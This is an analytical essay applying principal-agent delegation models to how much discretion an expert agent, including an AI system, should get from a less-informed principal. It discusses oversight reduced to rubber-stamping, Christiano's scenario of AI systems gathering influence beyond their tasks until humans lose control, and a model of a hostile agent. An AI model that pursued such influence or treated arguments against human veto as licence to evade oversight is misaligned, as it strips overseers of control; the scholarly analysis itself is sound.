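# How much discretion to give an agent that knows far more than its principal

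## The delegation problem and its terms

A delegation problem arises when someone with the right to make a decision knows less about it than someone else who could make it for them. Patients face this problem with surgeons, company boards with managers, and governments with central banks. Economists call the less informed party the principal and the better informed one the agent, and since the 1970s they have studied how much freedom the principal should give the agent. More recently, economists and philosophers have applied the same theory to AI systems. In that case, the agent could come to know far more than the principal, who might be unable to tell, even years later, whether a decision was good.

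British monetary policy illustrates the problem. The government sets an inflation target, currently 2%, and since May 1997 the Bank of England has set interest rates to meet it. The Bank's economists know more than ministers do about which rate the economy needs. But suppose the Bank's officials also dislike inflation slightly more than ministers do, and so prefer slightly higher rates. Ministers could let the Bank choose any rate, cap the rate it can choose, or ask for its opinion and set the rate themselves. Which option is best depends on how much more the Bank knows than ministers and how far their aims differ. It is harder to say whether the agent should get more freedom or less when the difference in knowledge becomes extreme.

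### The model

Bengt Holmström analysed the problem in his 1977 doctoral dissertation and in *On the Theory of Delegation*, published in 1984. His set-up is still the standard one. A single number, the state of the world, determines which decision is best for the principal. The agent knows the state exactly, while the principal knows only that it lies in a range of width L and regards every value in that range as equally likely. L is therefore the expertise gap, meaning how much more the agent knows than the principal.

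Write θ for the state and d for the decision. The two sides then have these losses:

- principal's loss = (d − θ)²
- agent's loss = (d − θ − b)²

The principal wants the decision to equal the state, and its loss is the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The agent wants a decision higher than the state by a fixed amount b, its bias. Anesi and Seidmann (2011), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, describe Holmström's version, in which the state lies between 0 and 1, and much of the later literature uses the same range. Letting the width of the range, L, vary allows the expertise gap to widen while the bias stays the same. A bias of 0.1 in the usual version corresponds to a bias of 0.1L here.

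Suppose ministers believe that the right interest rate lies between 2% and 6%, so that L is 4 percentage points, and that the Bank always wants a rate half a point higher than ministers would want if they knew what the Bank knows. If the right rate is 3%, the Bank picks 3.5% and ministers lose 0.25. If ministers had instead fixed the rate at 4%, the middle of their range, they would have lost 1. But if the right rate is 4%, fixing it at 4% loses them nothing, which is better than letting the Bank choose 4.5%. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) describes the trade-off: the principal has to give the agent discretion in order to use the agent's information, but the agent can use that discretion to tilt the decision its own way.

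### Four ways to reach a decision

The principal can decide alone. It then aims at the middle of its range and makes no use of what the agent knows.

It can ask for advice and keep the decision. Advice of this sort is cheap talk, which means that it costs nothing to give, nobody can prove it and it binds nobody. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much of it a sensible principal can believe. Suppose ministers took the Bank's stated ideal rate at face value. The Bank would add half a point to every report. Ministers would learn to take half a point off, the Bank would add more, and the exact figure would stop carrying information. Something vaguer survives. Crawford and Sobel showed that the agent in effect divides the range into bands and reports only which band the state lies in, and that the advice tells the principal more when the two sides'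 aims are closer. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one. The theorem stands.)

Full delegation is the opposite extreme. The agent does as it likes, so every decision reflects the true state but is b too high.

Holmström himself studied delegation within limits. The principal announces a set of permitted decisions, the delegation set, and the agent picks from it after learning the state. This set is the agent's discretion, and its width divided by L is the agent's share. If ministers allow any rate from 2% to 5%, the set is 3 points wide and the share is three-quarters. Since the agent in this model always wants a higher decision than the principal does, the limit that matters is the upper one.

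Limits of this kind are common. Semenov (2012), in *Delegation to a potentially uninformed agent*, lists bounds on central banks, price limits for regulated firms, tariff levels and legislative rules on what a committee may choose. A university also limits discretion in this way when it forbids departments to admit graduate students below a certain grade average. The permitted set can also exclude intermediate options. Anesi and Seidmann give the example of a jury that would like to convict the defendant of some crime. Jurors who think that the defendant may have committed murder, but definitely did not commit manslaughter, might settle on manslaughter as a compromise, which the judge's instructions forbid.

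### Why the model has no payments, and why the limits must bind

Payments could partly replace limits on the agent's decisions. If ministers could charge the Bank for each extra quarter-point, they could offset its preference for high rates. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, assume that the principal cannot commit to such payments, which reduces the problem to choosing the set of permitted decisions. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, give two reasons why an agent might receive a flat wage. The agent may be too risk-averse to respond to variable pay, or the principal's benefit may be impossible to specify in a contract. The second reason also applies in the extreme case, because a principal who cannot measure good results cannot tie a bonus to them. Ruling out payments is still a simplification, and Aghion and Tirole say that their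 model extends easily to an agent that responds to pay.

The need for commitment is less obvious. If ministers could revise each decision after seeing it, they would infer from a choice of 3.5% that the right rate was 3%, and cut the rate to 3%. A Bank that expected this would choose its rates with the correction in mind, and its choices would become another form of cheap talk. Anesi and Seidmann point out that delegation differs from the advice game only in that the principal moves first and commits itself to a response to every message. So a principal who wants the benefit of limited delegation must accept decisions that it can see are too high.

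In Britain, the commitment is written into law. The *Bank of England Act 1998* added the words "except in relation to monetary policy" to the Treasury's existing power to give the Bank directions. The Treasury still controls the goal, and must specify at least once a year how to define price stability (HM Treasury, 2025). The Bank ordinarily chooses the interest rate.

### Three kinds of ignorance

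The statement that a principal "does not know enough" can mean several different things, and arguments about discretion often slide from one to another.

It can mean that the principal does not know the state. The classic models contain this kind of ignorance, and L measures it.

The principal may also not know what the agent wants. The classic models leave this out. Semenov assumes that the bias is common knowledge, as do Anesi and Seidmann, meaning that each side knows it, knows that the other side knows it, and so on. The ministers in the example do not know whether the right rate is 3% or 5%, but they are certain that the Bank wants half a point extra, so they know where to put the cap. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, call the assumption unrealistic for AI systems. They accept that people sensibly rely on agents with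 somewhat different aims, such as a financial adviser who charges fees the client would rather not pay, or a doctor who spends less time on a case than the patient would wish. In both cases, though, the client or patient can guess the direction and rough size of the bias.

In *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025), a principal consults an AI about which patients to treat, without knowing whether the AI wants to help or to do harm. The harmful type's aims are the reverse of the principal's, so a small value of b can't describe its misalignment.

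Finally, the principal may be unable to judge the result once the decision has taken effect. Finding out afterwards whether a decision was right is ex post verification, and the classic model has no role for it. The story ends when the agent chooses. The principal cannot pay, punish or revise, so it makes no difference whether it ever learns what the state was. That omission is harmless as long as the principal already knows b. Once b is in doubt it matters a great deal, because past results are much of the evidence that a principal has about an agent's aims. A patient who cannot tell necessary surgery from unnecessary surgery will not discover, even after several operations, that the surgeon operates too often. (Economists call services of this type credence goods.)

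Monetary policy falls somewhere in between. Inflation figures are public, and under the rules as the Bank of England described them when the Act was new, the Governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor, the finance minister, if inflation is more than one percentage point from the target. In April 2026 the Governor had to explain why inflation was 3.3% in March. Anyone could see that inflation had missed the target, but it is much harder to tell whether the cause was poor decisions or events that nobody could have foreseen, and ministers got their explanation from the Bank itself.

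The standard model also assumes that the agent is an expert. Holmström's agent simply knows the state, while Semenov allows for an agent that may have learned nothing, and Ball and Gao for one that must spend effort to learn. Holmström's principal and agent also choose from the same line of numbers, which leaves out what Herrmann and colleagues call reach, the possibility that a capable AI has options no human has and runs into situations no human would have faced.

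### Formal and real authority

A delegation set specifies what the agent may do without approval, but it does not determine who actually controls the decision. Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. In their model, the principal and the agent both investigate a set of possible projects, and either may fail to learn what the projects are worth. If the principal learns this, it picks the project it prefers, whatever the agent recommends. Otherwise it cannot tell the projects apart and knows that at least one is very bad, so it approves the agent's proposal rather than risk choosing something worse. The agent then has real authority without formal authority. Aghion and Tirole describe the same pattern at several levels of a large company: shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may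 dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

This reasoning depends on the two sides' aims overlapping. Aghion and Tirole assume that the agent's favourite project benefits the principal somewhat, at least on average. If the agent might be hostile, an ignorant principal could do better by approving nothing. The reasoning also depends on whether the agent's information is hard, meaning the principal can verify it at no cost, or soft, meaning it is only a suggestion. Because the agent chooses which projects to report, even hard information lets the principal confirm only that a proposal has some value, not that the agent left out nothing better.

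Several papers apply the distinction to AI. According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a system that draws up the list of options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even when managers still sign off on the final decision. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) holds that a signature counts only if the person signing can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and overrule the recommendation in practice. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that preserve only the appearance of control.

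Aghion and Tirole treat rubber-stamping as an uninformed principal's best move, whereas the 2026 papers treat it as a failure. Both can be right, because approval may be sensible for someone who cannot assess the proposal, even though it leaves that person without control. If the principal is far enough behind, requiring a human to approve every decision may differ little from full delegation. A cap is different because the principal can see that 5.25% is more than 5% without understanding economics.

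### Three positions

Semenov credits Holmström with two results. Under the ally principle, a principal gives more discretion to an agent whose aims are closer to its own. Under the uncertainty principle, a principal gives more discretion the less it knows about the state of the world relative to the agent. The dispute is over whether the uncertainty principle holds when this gap in knowledge is extreme.

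- **More discretion.** The principal should widen the agent's freedom as the expertise gap grows, because its own ignorance becomes more costly while the agent's bias stays the same.
- **Capped discretion.** The principal should limit how much the agent can affect, however wide the gap, because freedom that lets an aligned agent do more good also lets a misaligned one do more harm, a trade-off that Fudenberg and Liang model.
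- **Discretion matched to checking.** The principal should extend the agent's freedom only as far as it can verify that the agent is reliable, an approach close to the "graduated autonomy" of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), under which AI agents earn looser approval requirements by their demonstrated performance.

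## The case for more discretion as the expertise gap widens

The case for more discretion depends on how the loss from the principal's ignorance compares with the loss from the agent's bias. Both losses can be calculated in Holmström's model.

### The price of deciding alone

In the interest-rate example, the right rate can be anywhere from 2% to 6%, a range of width L = 4, and the Bank's bias b is half a point. If ministers decide alone, their expected loss is the average squared error, L²/12, or 1.33. If they delegate fully, their loss is b², or 0.25, whatever the right rate is.

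Full delegation is therefore better than deciding alone whenever b² is smaller than L²/12, or b is below about 0.29L. For these ministers the threshold is 1.15 points, so they would do better to let the Bank decide even if it wanted rates a full point too high. If the range doubles, so that the right rate may lie anywhere from 0% to 8%, the expected loss from deciding alone quadruples to 5.33 and the threshold doubles to 2.3 points, while the expected loss from full delegation stays at 0.25.

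### Where the cap belongs

Ministers can do a little better than full delegation by capping the rate. The level of the cap matters only in the states where it binds, and in those states the Bank sets the rate at the cap. Ministers therefore want the cap to equal the average right rate across those states.

That condition determines where the cap goes. If rates are measured from the bottom of the range, the right rate runs from 0 to L. A cap of c binds whenever the right rate is above c − b, because the Bank then wants more than c. The right rates between c − b and L average (c − b + L)/2, which equals c when c = L − b. In the example the cap should be 5.5%. It binds when the right rate is between 5% and 6%, and those rates average 5.5%.

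The lowest rate the Bank ever wants is b and the highest it may choose is L − b, so it has discretion of width L − 2b. The expected loss follows from the two cases:

- With probability (L − 2b)/L the cap does not bind, and ministers lose b² as before.
- With probability 2b/L it binds. The error is then equally likely to fall anywhere between −b and b, and its average square is b²/3.

Together these come to b² − 4b³/(3L), or 0.208 in the example. Once b reaches L/2, the width is zero, and the principal loses nothing by fixing the decision at the middle of its range. As Anesi and Seidmann recount, Melumad and Shibano proved in 1991 that no other set of permitted decisions does better, and later authors proved that randomising between decisions also does not help.

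The width L − 2b reflects both of Holmström's principles, since it shrinks as the bias b grows and expands with the gap L. The agent's share, 1 − 2b/L, approaches 100% as L increases. Anesi and Seidmann also calculate the value of delegation as the loss from deciding alone minus the loss from delegating with the best cap. This value rises with L as long as b is below L/2, which is exactly when delegation is worthwhile.

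As the expertise gap widens, the principal's loss under the best cap rises slowly but never exceeds b². The cap also becomes less useful, because it binds in a smaller fraction of cases.

### Why advice falls behind

Unverifiable advice, or "cheap talk", gets worse as the expertise gap widens. This is a problem for a principal who is nervous about handing over control and might prefer to keep the decision and ask the agent for advice.

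The reason lies in the widths of Crawford and Sobel's bands. Ministers who learn only which band the right rate is in will choose the midpoint of that band. If the right rate is exactly on the border between two bands, the Bank must be indifferent between the two midpoints, or it would misreport rates near the border. Since it wants a rate b above the border, the midpoints must average the border plus b, which happens only if each band is 4b wider than the one below it. With b = 0.1 and L = 1, only two bands fit, with widths of 0.3 and 0.7. With L = 10, seven fit, but the widest covers 2.63, so ministers learn rather little when the Bank reports that band.

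With N bands the principal's expected loss is L²/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. The table gives the results for a bias of 0.1.

| Expertise gap L | Deciding alone | Best cheap talk | Full delegation | Best cap | Agent's share under the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.031 (2 messages) | 0.010 | 0.0087 | 80% |
| 10 | 8.33 | 0.33 (7 messages) | 0.010 | 0.0099 | 98% |
| 100 | 833 | 3.33 (22 messages) | 0.010 | 0.00999 | 99.8% |

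Each tenfold increase in the gap, L, multiplies the principal's loss from deciding alone by a hundred and the loss from relying on advice by about ten, while the loss from full delegation stays the same. The best cap cuts the loss from full delegation by 13% when L is 1, but by only about 0.1% when L is 100. For wide gaps the loss from advice is close to bL/3, where b is the agent's bias, so even a small bias causes a large loss if the gap is wide enough.

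The formula also shows that informative advice never beats full delegation in this model, because with two or more bands the second term alone is at least b². Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, proved more generally that a principal prefers delegating to a better-informed agent over communicating with it, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Dominguez Martinez and Sloof (2016), in *Communication versus (Restricted) Delegation*, explain the intuition: an agent with full discretion shifts each decision by its bias, whereas an adviser with the same bias distorts the information by an order of magnitude more.

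Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. An agent that expects a veto will propose what the principal is likely to pass, so its proposals reflect less of what it knows than its own decisions would have. Requiring human sign-off can therefore do harm, even when it is meant as a precaution.

Dominguez Martinez and Sloof point out that his result assumes the principal knows the agent's bias, the agent is fully informed, and the principal has no private information. When the bias is uncertain, they note, advice becomes more effective and can outperform delegation. The result can also change when the agent chooses what to learn. In a model by Deimen and Szalay (2016), an expert decides how much to find out about its own interests and how much about the decision-maker's. An expert that makes the decision itself learns only about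 its own interests, while one that has to persuade the decision-maker also learns about the decision-maker's. The decision-maker in their model always prefers to keep the decision and listen to the expert's advice.

### Legislatures and agencies

Political scientists have used the same model to study why legislatures hand power to government agencies. In the usual version, the outcome depends on both the policy and a random shock, which the agency can observe and the legislature cannot. The greater the possible shock, the more the legislature gains by letting the agency adjust for it.

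Some evidence suggests that principals behave this way. Anesi and Seidmann cite a 2002 study by Volden as strong support for the uncertainty principle, and a 2007 paper by Acemoglu and colleagues which found that firms in riskier environments are more likely to decentralise. The evidence for the ally principle is weaker. *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo 2010) reviews tests of whether American legislatures delegate less when different parties control the legislature and the executive. Epstein and O'Halloran found that Congress did delegate less in those periods. Volden, who studied state welfare programmes from 1935 to 1996, found no association. Huber, Shipan and colleagues measured discretion by the detail of state Medicaid statutes, and Jo considers their results unclear. All of these studies use divided government as a stand-in for bias, which nobody can measure directly.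 They also concern ordinary differences in expertise, where agencies know somewhat more than legislators, who have staff and voters to tell them when a programme is going badly.

*Politics, Delegation, and Bureaucracy* (Huber and Shipan, 2009) identifies four core arguments that recur across these models and reviews newer models in which the reasoning behind those arguments fails. The uncertainty principle therefore holds only under certain conditions.

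The case for delegation does not depend on the principal especially disliking large errors. Suppose that ministers' loss were simply the size of the error, so that a two-point mistake was twice as bad as a one-point mistake rather than four times as bad. Their average loss would be L/4 if they decided alone and b if they delegated fully. Full delegation would still be better once the gap was wide enough, and the threshold for b would fall only from 0.29L to 0.25L. *Spatial Models of Delegation* (Bendor and Meirowitz, 2004) likewise finds that surprisingly few results in the literature as a whole depend on risk aversion.

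They found that many of those results do depend on an assumption that had attracted much less attention: in the standard model, the shock is equally large whichever policy the legislature picks. Real policies often differ in how uncertain their results are. A legislature that renews an existing programme has a fair idea of what it will get, but one that replaces it with something untried does not. An ignorant principal can then protect itself by staying close to what it knows, so the loss from deciding alone may not grow in step with how much more the agent knows. However, the principal forgoes whatever the untried policies might have achieved.

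How much discretion to give also depends on the shape of the principal's beliefs. The calculations above assume that every state in the range is equally likely and that the range widens evenly on both sides. According to Anesi and Seidmann, Holmström showed that greater risk leads to wider discretion when losses are quadratic, but may not when they take another form. Laussel and Long (2019) find that, in their model of voters and politicians, uncertainty about the state widens the agent's discretion, while uncertainty about the agent's bias narrows it.

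A principal might also not know how likely the various states are. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) studies this case with the same quadratic losses, using the example of a head office deciding how far to trust a local manager with investment. Without probabilities to average over, the head office minimises its worst possible regret across all states. Its best rule still gives the manager discretion, but it sets a default and randomises both the hurdle for departing from that default and the range of choices beyond it. There is still a case for delegating under this much ignorance, but the best rule is no longer a simple cap, and few organisations would recognise it.

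Jo drops the assumption that the agent has a single set of aims. In her model, a subordinate drafts the policy and a boss can change it only at a cost, so the subordinate can depart somewhat from what the boss wants without being overruled. If the civil servants lean one way, the legislature does best to appoint a boss who leans the other way, so that the resulting compromise matches what the legislature wants. The ally principle therefore fails even though everyone inside the agency is fully informed. The bias that matters in such an agency is that of its final decision, which need not match the bias of any person in it.

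### Uneven beliefs and imperfect experts

In most of this literature, the state can take any value in a range. Anesi and Seidmann consider the case of only a few possible states, as in their jury example. They conclude that the uncertainty principle still holds if the states are equally likely and the principal's uncertainty grows because states are added at both ends of the range. The principle can fail if some states are more likely than others.

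Suppose, for example, that the Bank's bias is 0.9 points, that the right rate is equally likely to be 2% or 4%, and that ministers permit only those two rates. When the right rate is 2%, the Bank wants 2.9%, which is closer to 2% than to 4%, so it chooses 2%. When the right rate is 4%, it chooses 4%. Ministers lose nothing in either case. If they decided alone, they would choose 3% and lose 1, so delegation is worth 1 to them.

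Now suppose that the right rate, in the case where it was 2%, is either 1.8% or 2.2% with equal probability. If it is 2.2%, the Bank wants 3.1%, which is closer to 4% than to 2%, so under the old menu it would choose 4%. To prevent this, ministers have to raise both options, and the best they can do is permit 2.1% and 4.1%. Their expected loss is then 0.03, compared with 1.02 if they decided alone. Delegation is therefore worth 0.99, slightly less than before, even though the principal now knows less.

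The failure comes from the gaps between the states. When there were two well-separated possibilities, ministers could hold the Bank to exactly the right answer with a menu that had nothing in the middle, and a little extra uncertainty spoiled that arrangement. Anesi and Seidmann prove that as the principal adds equally likely states between fixed endpoints, the best menu fills in until it becomes Holmström's capped interval. The principle holds in that model, but this depends on the probabilities being even as well as on the number of states. A principal that considers a thousand states but puts nearly all the probability on two of them has no such guarantee.

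Another of their results counts more heavily against the idea that a more knowledgeable agent is always better. In Holmström's own model, whenever delegation is valuable, some less expert agent would serve the principal better than one that knows the state exactly. In the earlier example, the Bank has a bias of half a point and the right rate lies between 2% and 6%. If the Bank knows only which whole-point band the right rate is in, ministers can permit 2.5%, 3.5%, 4.5% and 5.5%. When the Bank learns that the right rate is between 2% and 3%, its best guess is 2.5% and it would like 3%, exactly halfway between two permitted rates. It chooses 2.5%, provided that it settles ties in ministers' favour or its bias is slightly under half a point. The same happens in every band, so ministers' expected loss is 1/12, or 0.083, compared with 0.208 at best when the Bank knows the right rate exactly.

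The coarser agent does better because it cannot use fine distinctions to push the decision its own way. An expert that knew the right rate to be 2.6% would want 3.1% and would choose 3.5%. In general, an agent that knows the state only to within bands of width 2b can reduce the principal's loss to b²/3, a third of the loss under full delegation to an agent with unlimited expertise. This matters when the principal is choosing which agent to appoint, but it is no reason to take the decision back from an expert it already has. At a gap of 10 and a bias of 0.1, the principal's losses under the two agents differ by less than 0.007, while it would lose 8.33 by deciding alone.

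### Delegation in the laboratory

Dominguez Martinez and Sloof tested how people choose between listening and delegating. They recruited 230 participants at the University of Amsterdam, made half of them managers and half workers, and formed new pairs each round. One of three projects, A, B or C, had to be chosen, and the best one depended on which of four states had come up. Only the worker saw the state. Both preferred A in state 1, B in state 2 and C in state 3, but in state 4 their interests conflicted. Project A gave the manager 120 points and the worker 10, C gave the manager 10 and the worker 120, and B was a compromise that gave each of them 80.

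The conflict state came up 25% of the time in one version of the game and 40% of the time in the other. Managers who delegated could first strike projects off the worker's list. A manager who wants the most points should strike off nothing in the first version and project C in the second.

Managers did roughly that. Over the last ten of twenty rounds, they left all three projects available in 66% of cases when conflict was rarer. When it was more common, they did so in 13% of cases and usually left two, which is consistent with the ally principle. The restrictions also did little to reduce workers' goodwill. When state 3 came up and project C was off the list, workers spitefully picked the option that was worse for both in only 5 to 7% of cases. When workers had full freedom in the conflict state, they chose the compromise in 15 to 25% of cases, though they didn't have to.

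The surprising result came from rounds in which the worker could only send a message, such as "The state is 3" or "I recommend project C", and the manager then decided. The standard prediction was that these messages would only help the manager tell state 1 from the other states.

| Manager's average points | Conflict in 25% of rounds | Conflict in 40% of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation, predicted | 72.3 | 68.1 |
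| Delegation, actual | 71.3 | 64.0 |
| Communication, predicted | 67.3 | 69.0 |
| Communication, actual | 72.0 | 74.4 |

When managers could choose between the two arrangements, they delegated only 40% and 36% of the time.

Honesty does not explain why messages worked so well. In the conflict state, workers hid the conflict in about 95% of cases. Dominguez Martinez and Sloof also ran a separate test of lying. A quarter of the workers always told the truth in that test, but workers' behavior there was almost unrelated to how often they lied in the main game. The managers were not especially gullible either.

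Their preferred explanation is that both sides bluffed and hedged. When a worker claimed state 3, managers chose C only about half the time and mostly chose A otherwise, so a worker who lied about the conflict state risked ending up with 10 points. Many claimed state 2 instead, which usually got them the compromise. Because not every worker in the conflict state claimed state 3, the claim stayed believable enough for managers to act on it some of the time. If both sides mix their choices in the right proportions, neither can gain by changing, and managers should earn 74.3 and 74.8 points. Their actual earnings were not significantly different.

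The experiment is good evidence that advice can compete with delegation when the two sides mostly agree and occasionally clash. It is much weaker evidence about a widening expertise gap, because Dominguez Martinez and Sloof varied how often interests conflicted but kept the worker's advantage fixed at knowing which of four states had occurred. Their explanation also requires a manager who hedges between two projects because it is indifferent between them. In Holmström's setting, where losses are quadratic and the principal can choose any point on a line, the principal always has a single best decision given its beliefs, so this kind of hedging cannot make advice competitive there.

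### From economic agents to AI

Herrmann and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI systems without assuming that the principal knows the agent's bias. They ask when a principal, given its beliefs about an AI's accuracy and aims, should expect to do better by letting the AI decide. In a particular context, this can be so even if the AI is considerably misaligned, provided its judgement is good enough. But the principal must regard the AI as almost perfectly aligned to be willing to hand over every possible decision.

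One of their examples shows why it can make sense to delegate to an agent whose individual choices one would dispute. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of rain will be offered a bet on it, at a price not yet known. An adviser always leans the right way but is far too timid, putting the chance at 60% when rain is certain and 40% when it is impossible. The adviser will turn down some bets that it should take, but it never does worse than the person would alone, so the person should let it decide whatever the price.

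In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson drew a broader lesson from the economics of agency. He was responding to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had described a gradual way for AI to go wrong. Christiano worried that machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure quickly, such as profit or few complaints, than the things people actually care about. Companies, advisers and police forces run by AI would come to optimise the measurements, and people would slowly lose influence over society's direction. AI systems that sought influence for its own sake might also spread, and eventually so many could fail at once that humanity would not recover.

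Hanson read this as a claim about agency failure. Agency rent is economists' term for what an agent gains because others cannot see everything it knows and does. Hanson expected rents and losses to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. Christiano's argument seemed to require losses to grow so much faster than gains that the principal ended up ruined. Hanson knew of no support for this among what he counted as 234,000 papers on the subject. Economists usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, and so in effect infinitely smart, and still find modest rents.

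Hanson gave the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs agents to help run the kingdom. He argued that it is far from obvious that the child does worse on average by choosing a more capable agent, or that the child's losses are greatest when the agents are as capable as possible, and he suspected the opposite.

Christiano disagreed that his scenario required unusually high rents, arguing that AI systems could accumulate ordinary rents and later use the resulting influence outside their assigned tasks. Agency models would then not measure the greatest damage. For example, a manager who pads his expenses is collecting a rent, but if he uses the money to buy a gun and shoots the owner, a model of expense claims would not include that harm.

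There are also reasons to doubt that we can learn much from the literature's silence on clever agents. Very few of its models include a principal that reasons less well than its agent. When economists limit people's rationality, they tend to limit both sides equally or to study a sophisticated firm, as principal, that exploits a naive customer. A model in which both sides reason perfectly cannot show what happens when only one does. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, which rules out the unforeseen action that worries many AI researchers. And they assume that somebody can enforce the contract. The models of limited delegation make a similar assumption, since the Bank in the example never finds a way round the cap.

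A modest change in how an agent's effort affects outcomes can completely change the best contract, so a finding about salespeople or executives may not apply to a very different kind of agent.

Hanson was not persuaded by these objections. He had claimed only that the burden of argument lies with those who think AI is radically different from the cases the literature covers, not that the literature proved large rents impossible. He pointed out that every theory's conclusions depend on its assumptions, so this alone is no reason to set one theory aside. Real employers are also often unaware of what their employees could do, and if models that ignore this missed a large share of real agency problems, economists would have had strong reason to build better ones. He concluded that either unawareness of what AI could do differs in kind or scale from ordinary unawareness, or his critics should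 make the useful contribution of modelling it.

Patients and investors mostly get by when they hire people whose options they could not begin to list, so the point about everyday unawareness has some merit. But they have help from courts, professional bodies and rival experts who can expose bad work. Hanson's own account suggests that this help matters, because he wrote that agency is harder when more of the agent's information and actions are hidden from the principal and from other agents, when information about outcomes is noisier, and when agents can coordinate more easily. His claim about smarter agents holds only if all of these stay the same. A widening expertise gap means by definition that more information is hidden, and an agent that knows far more than everyone else has few rivals able to check its work.

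In Holmström's model, more hidden information does very little harm to a principal who delegates, because the loss never exceeds b², where b is the gap between the action the agent prefers and the one that is best for the principal. A child monarch whose regent would like taxes to be slightly too high should therefore leave the regent almost entirely free. If the regent may want the throne, b could be so large that the bound gives the monarch no useful protection.

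## The case for limits when the agent's aims are uncertain

A principal who knows the agent's bias can work out where to cap the agent's discretion and how much they will lose by delegating. A child monarch whose regent asks for more power can't work this out, because a regent who wants slightly higher taxes would make the same request as one who wants the throne.

### The two uncertainty principles

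Laussel and Long (2019), in *Tying the Politicians' Hands*, ask what a principal should do when it does not know the agent's bias. The principal is the median voter, who writes a constitution without knowing which politician will later hold office. The politician will know the state of the world, such as how serious a military threat is, and will choose a policy, such as how much to spend on defence. The voter does not know how hawkish the politician will be, or even whether the politician will want to spend more or less than the voter would.

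The interest-rate example can take the same form. The right rate lies between 2% and 6%, so L is 4 points, but the Bank's bias is now equally likely to be anything from τ points too low to τ points too high. Laussel and Long prove that the principal should set both a floor and a cap, each τ/2 inside its end of the range, which leaves the agent a range of width L − τ. If the bias could be as large as one point, the Bank may choose between 2.5% and 5.5%. If the bias could be no larger than half a point, the limits widen to 2.25% and 5.75%. If ministers knew less about the economy, so that the right rate could be anywhere from 0% to 8%, a bias of up to one point would call for limits of 0.5% and 7.5%.

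As with a known bias, the cap should equal the average right rate in the cases where it binds. A Bank that wants 6.2% may have strong evidence that the economy needs a high rate, or it may simply like high rates. When its tastes can vary more, an extreme request is more likely to reflect taste, so the average right rate behind high requests is lower and the cap should come down. The floor should go up for the same reason. Greater uncertainty about the economy has the opposite effect, because an extreme request is then more likely to reflect extreme conditions. Laussel and Long call these results the bias-uncertainty principle and the state-uncertainty principle.

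Upper and lower limits make sense when nobody can predict which way the agent will err. Laussel and Long give the example of Canadian rules that set a minimum and a maximum on what pensioners may withdraw from a pension account each year. The government acts for an unbiased version of each pensioner, but it does not know whether the actual pensioner at seventy will spend too much, leaving too little for age eighty, or spend too little.

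This model supports tight limits less than the bias-uncertainty principle might suggest. The agent's share of the range is 1 − τ/L, which still approaches 100% as the expertise gap L widens, provided the possible bias τ stays the same size. The principal's average loss from full delegation is τ²/3, however large L is. Full delegation therefore beats deciding alone whenever τ is less than half of L, which Laussel and Long assume throughout. Doubt about the agent's aims justifies keeping a large part of the range off limits only if the possible bias is large compared with the gap, as it would be for an agent that might want anything.

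### Letting the agent choose its own limits

A principal unsure of the agent's bias might try to discover it by offering a choice of limits. American regulators did something similar when they let regional telephone companies choose between price caps and earnings-sharing plans. Tanner's *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias* (2018) studies a principal who knows that the agent is biased toward higher actions, but not by how much. The agent knows its own bias and chooses among several sets of permitted actions before learning the state.

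Offering a choice of unbroken ranges cannot separate more biased agents from less biased ones. The principal would like to give the more biased agent a lower cap, but that agent most wants a high cap, so it would pick the range meant for a less biased agent. The principal can make that range less attractive by removing options from the middle. In one of Tanner's examples, the state lies between 0 and 1, the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4, and the principal's loss is the size of the error. The best single range runs from 0.1 to 0.7. The principal does better by offering a choice of two sets, one covering 0.1 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.7, and the other covering 0.4 to 0.69. The more biased agent accepts a slightly lower cap to keep the middle options, while the less biased agent accepts the gap to keep the low ones.

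But a gap in the permitted decisions forces the agent to jump between distant options, which makes its errors more variable. Tanner proves that with quadratic losses, or any power loss that weights large errors even more heavily, the harm from the gap outweighs the benefit of separating the agents, for any number of possible biases and any probabilities. The best policy is a single cap for every agent, which falls or stays the same as the pool of possible agents becomes more biased. So the principals most harmed by large errors gain nothing by letting an agent reveal its bias through the limits it prefers. Tanner's agents all want roughly what the principal wants, plus a little more, and none of them is hostile.

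### An agent that may be hostile

The following calculation, which does not come from the literature, slightly changes Holmström's model to show the effect of a hostile agent. With probability p, the agent is hostile and picks the permitted decision furthest from the right one. Otherwise it shares the principal's aims exactly. The principal permits an interval of decisions centred on the middle of its range, and s is the interval's length as a fraction of L.

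An aligned agent makes errors only when the state falls outside the interval, and then picks the nearest edge. A hostile agent always picks the far edge. The expected losses are:

- aligned agent: (1 − s)³ × L²/12
- hostile agent: (1 + 3s + 3s²) × L²/12

If we weight these by 1 − p and p and choose s to minimise the total, we get (1 − p)(1 − s)² = p(1 + 2s). The table compares the results with the principal's loss from deciding alone, L²/12.

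| Probability that the agent is hostile | Best share | Loss under the best limits, relative to deciding alone | Loss under full delegation, relative to deciding alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84% | 6% | 7% |
| 5% | 65% | 25% | 35% |
| 10% | 52% | 44% | 70% |
| 25% | 28% | 80% | 175% |
| 50% | 0% | 100% | 350% |

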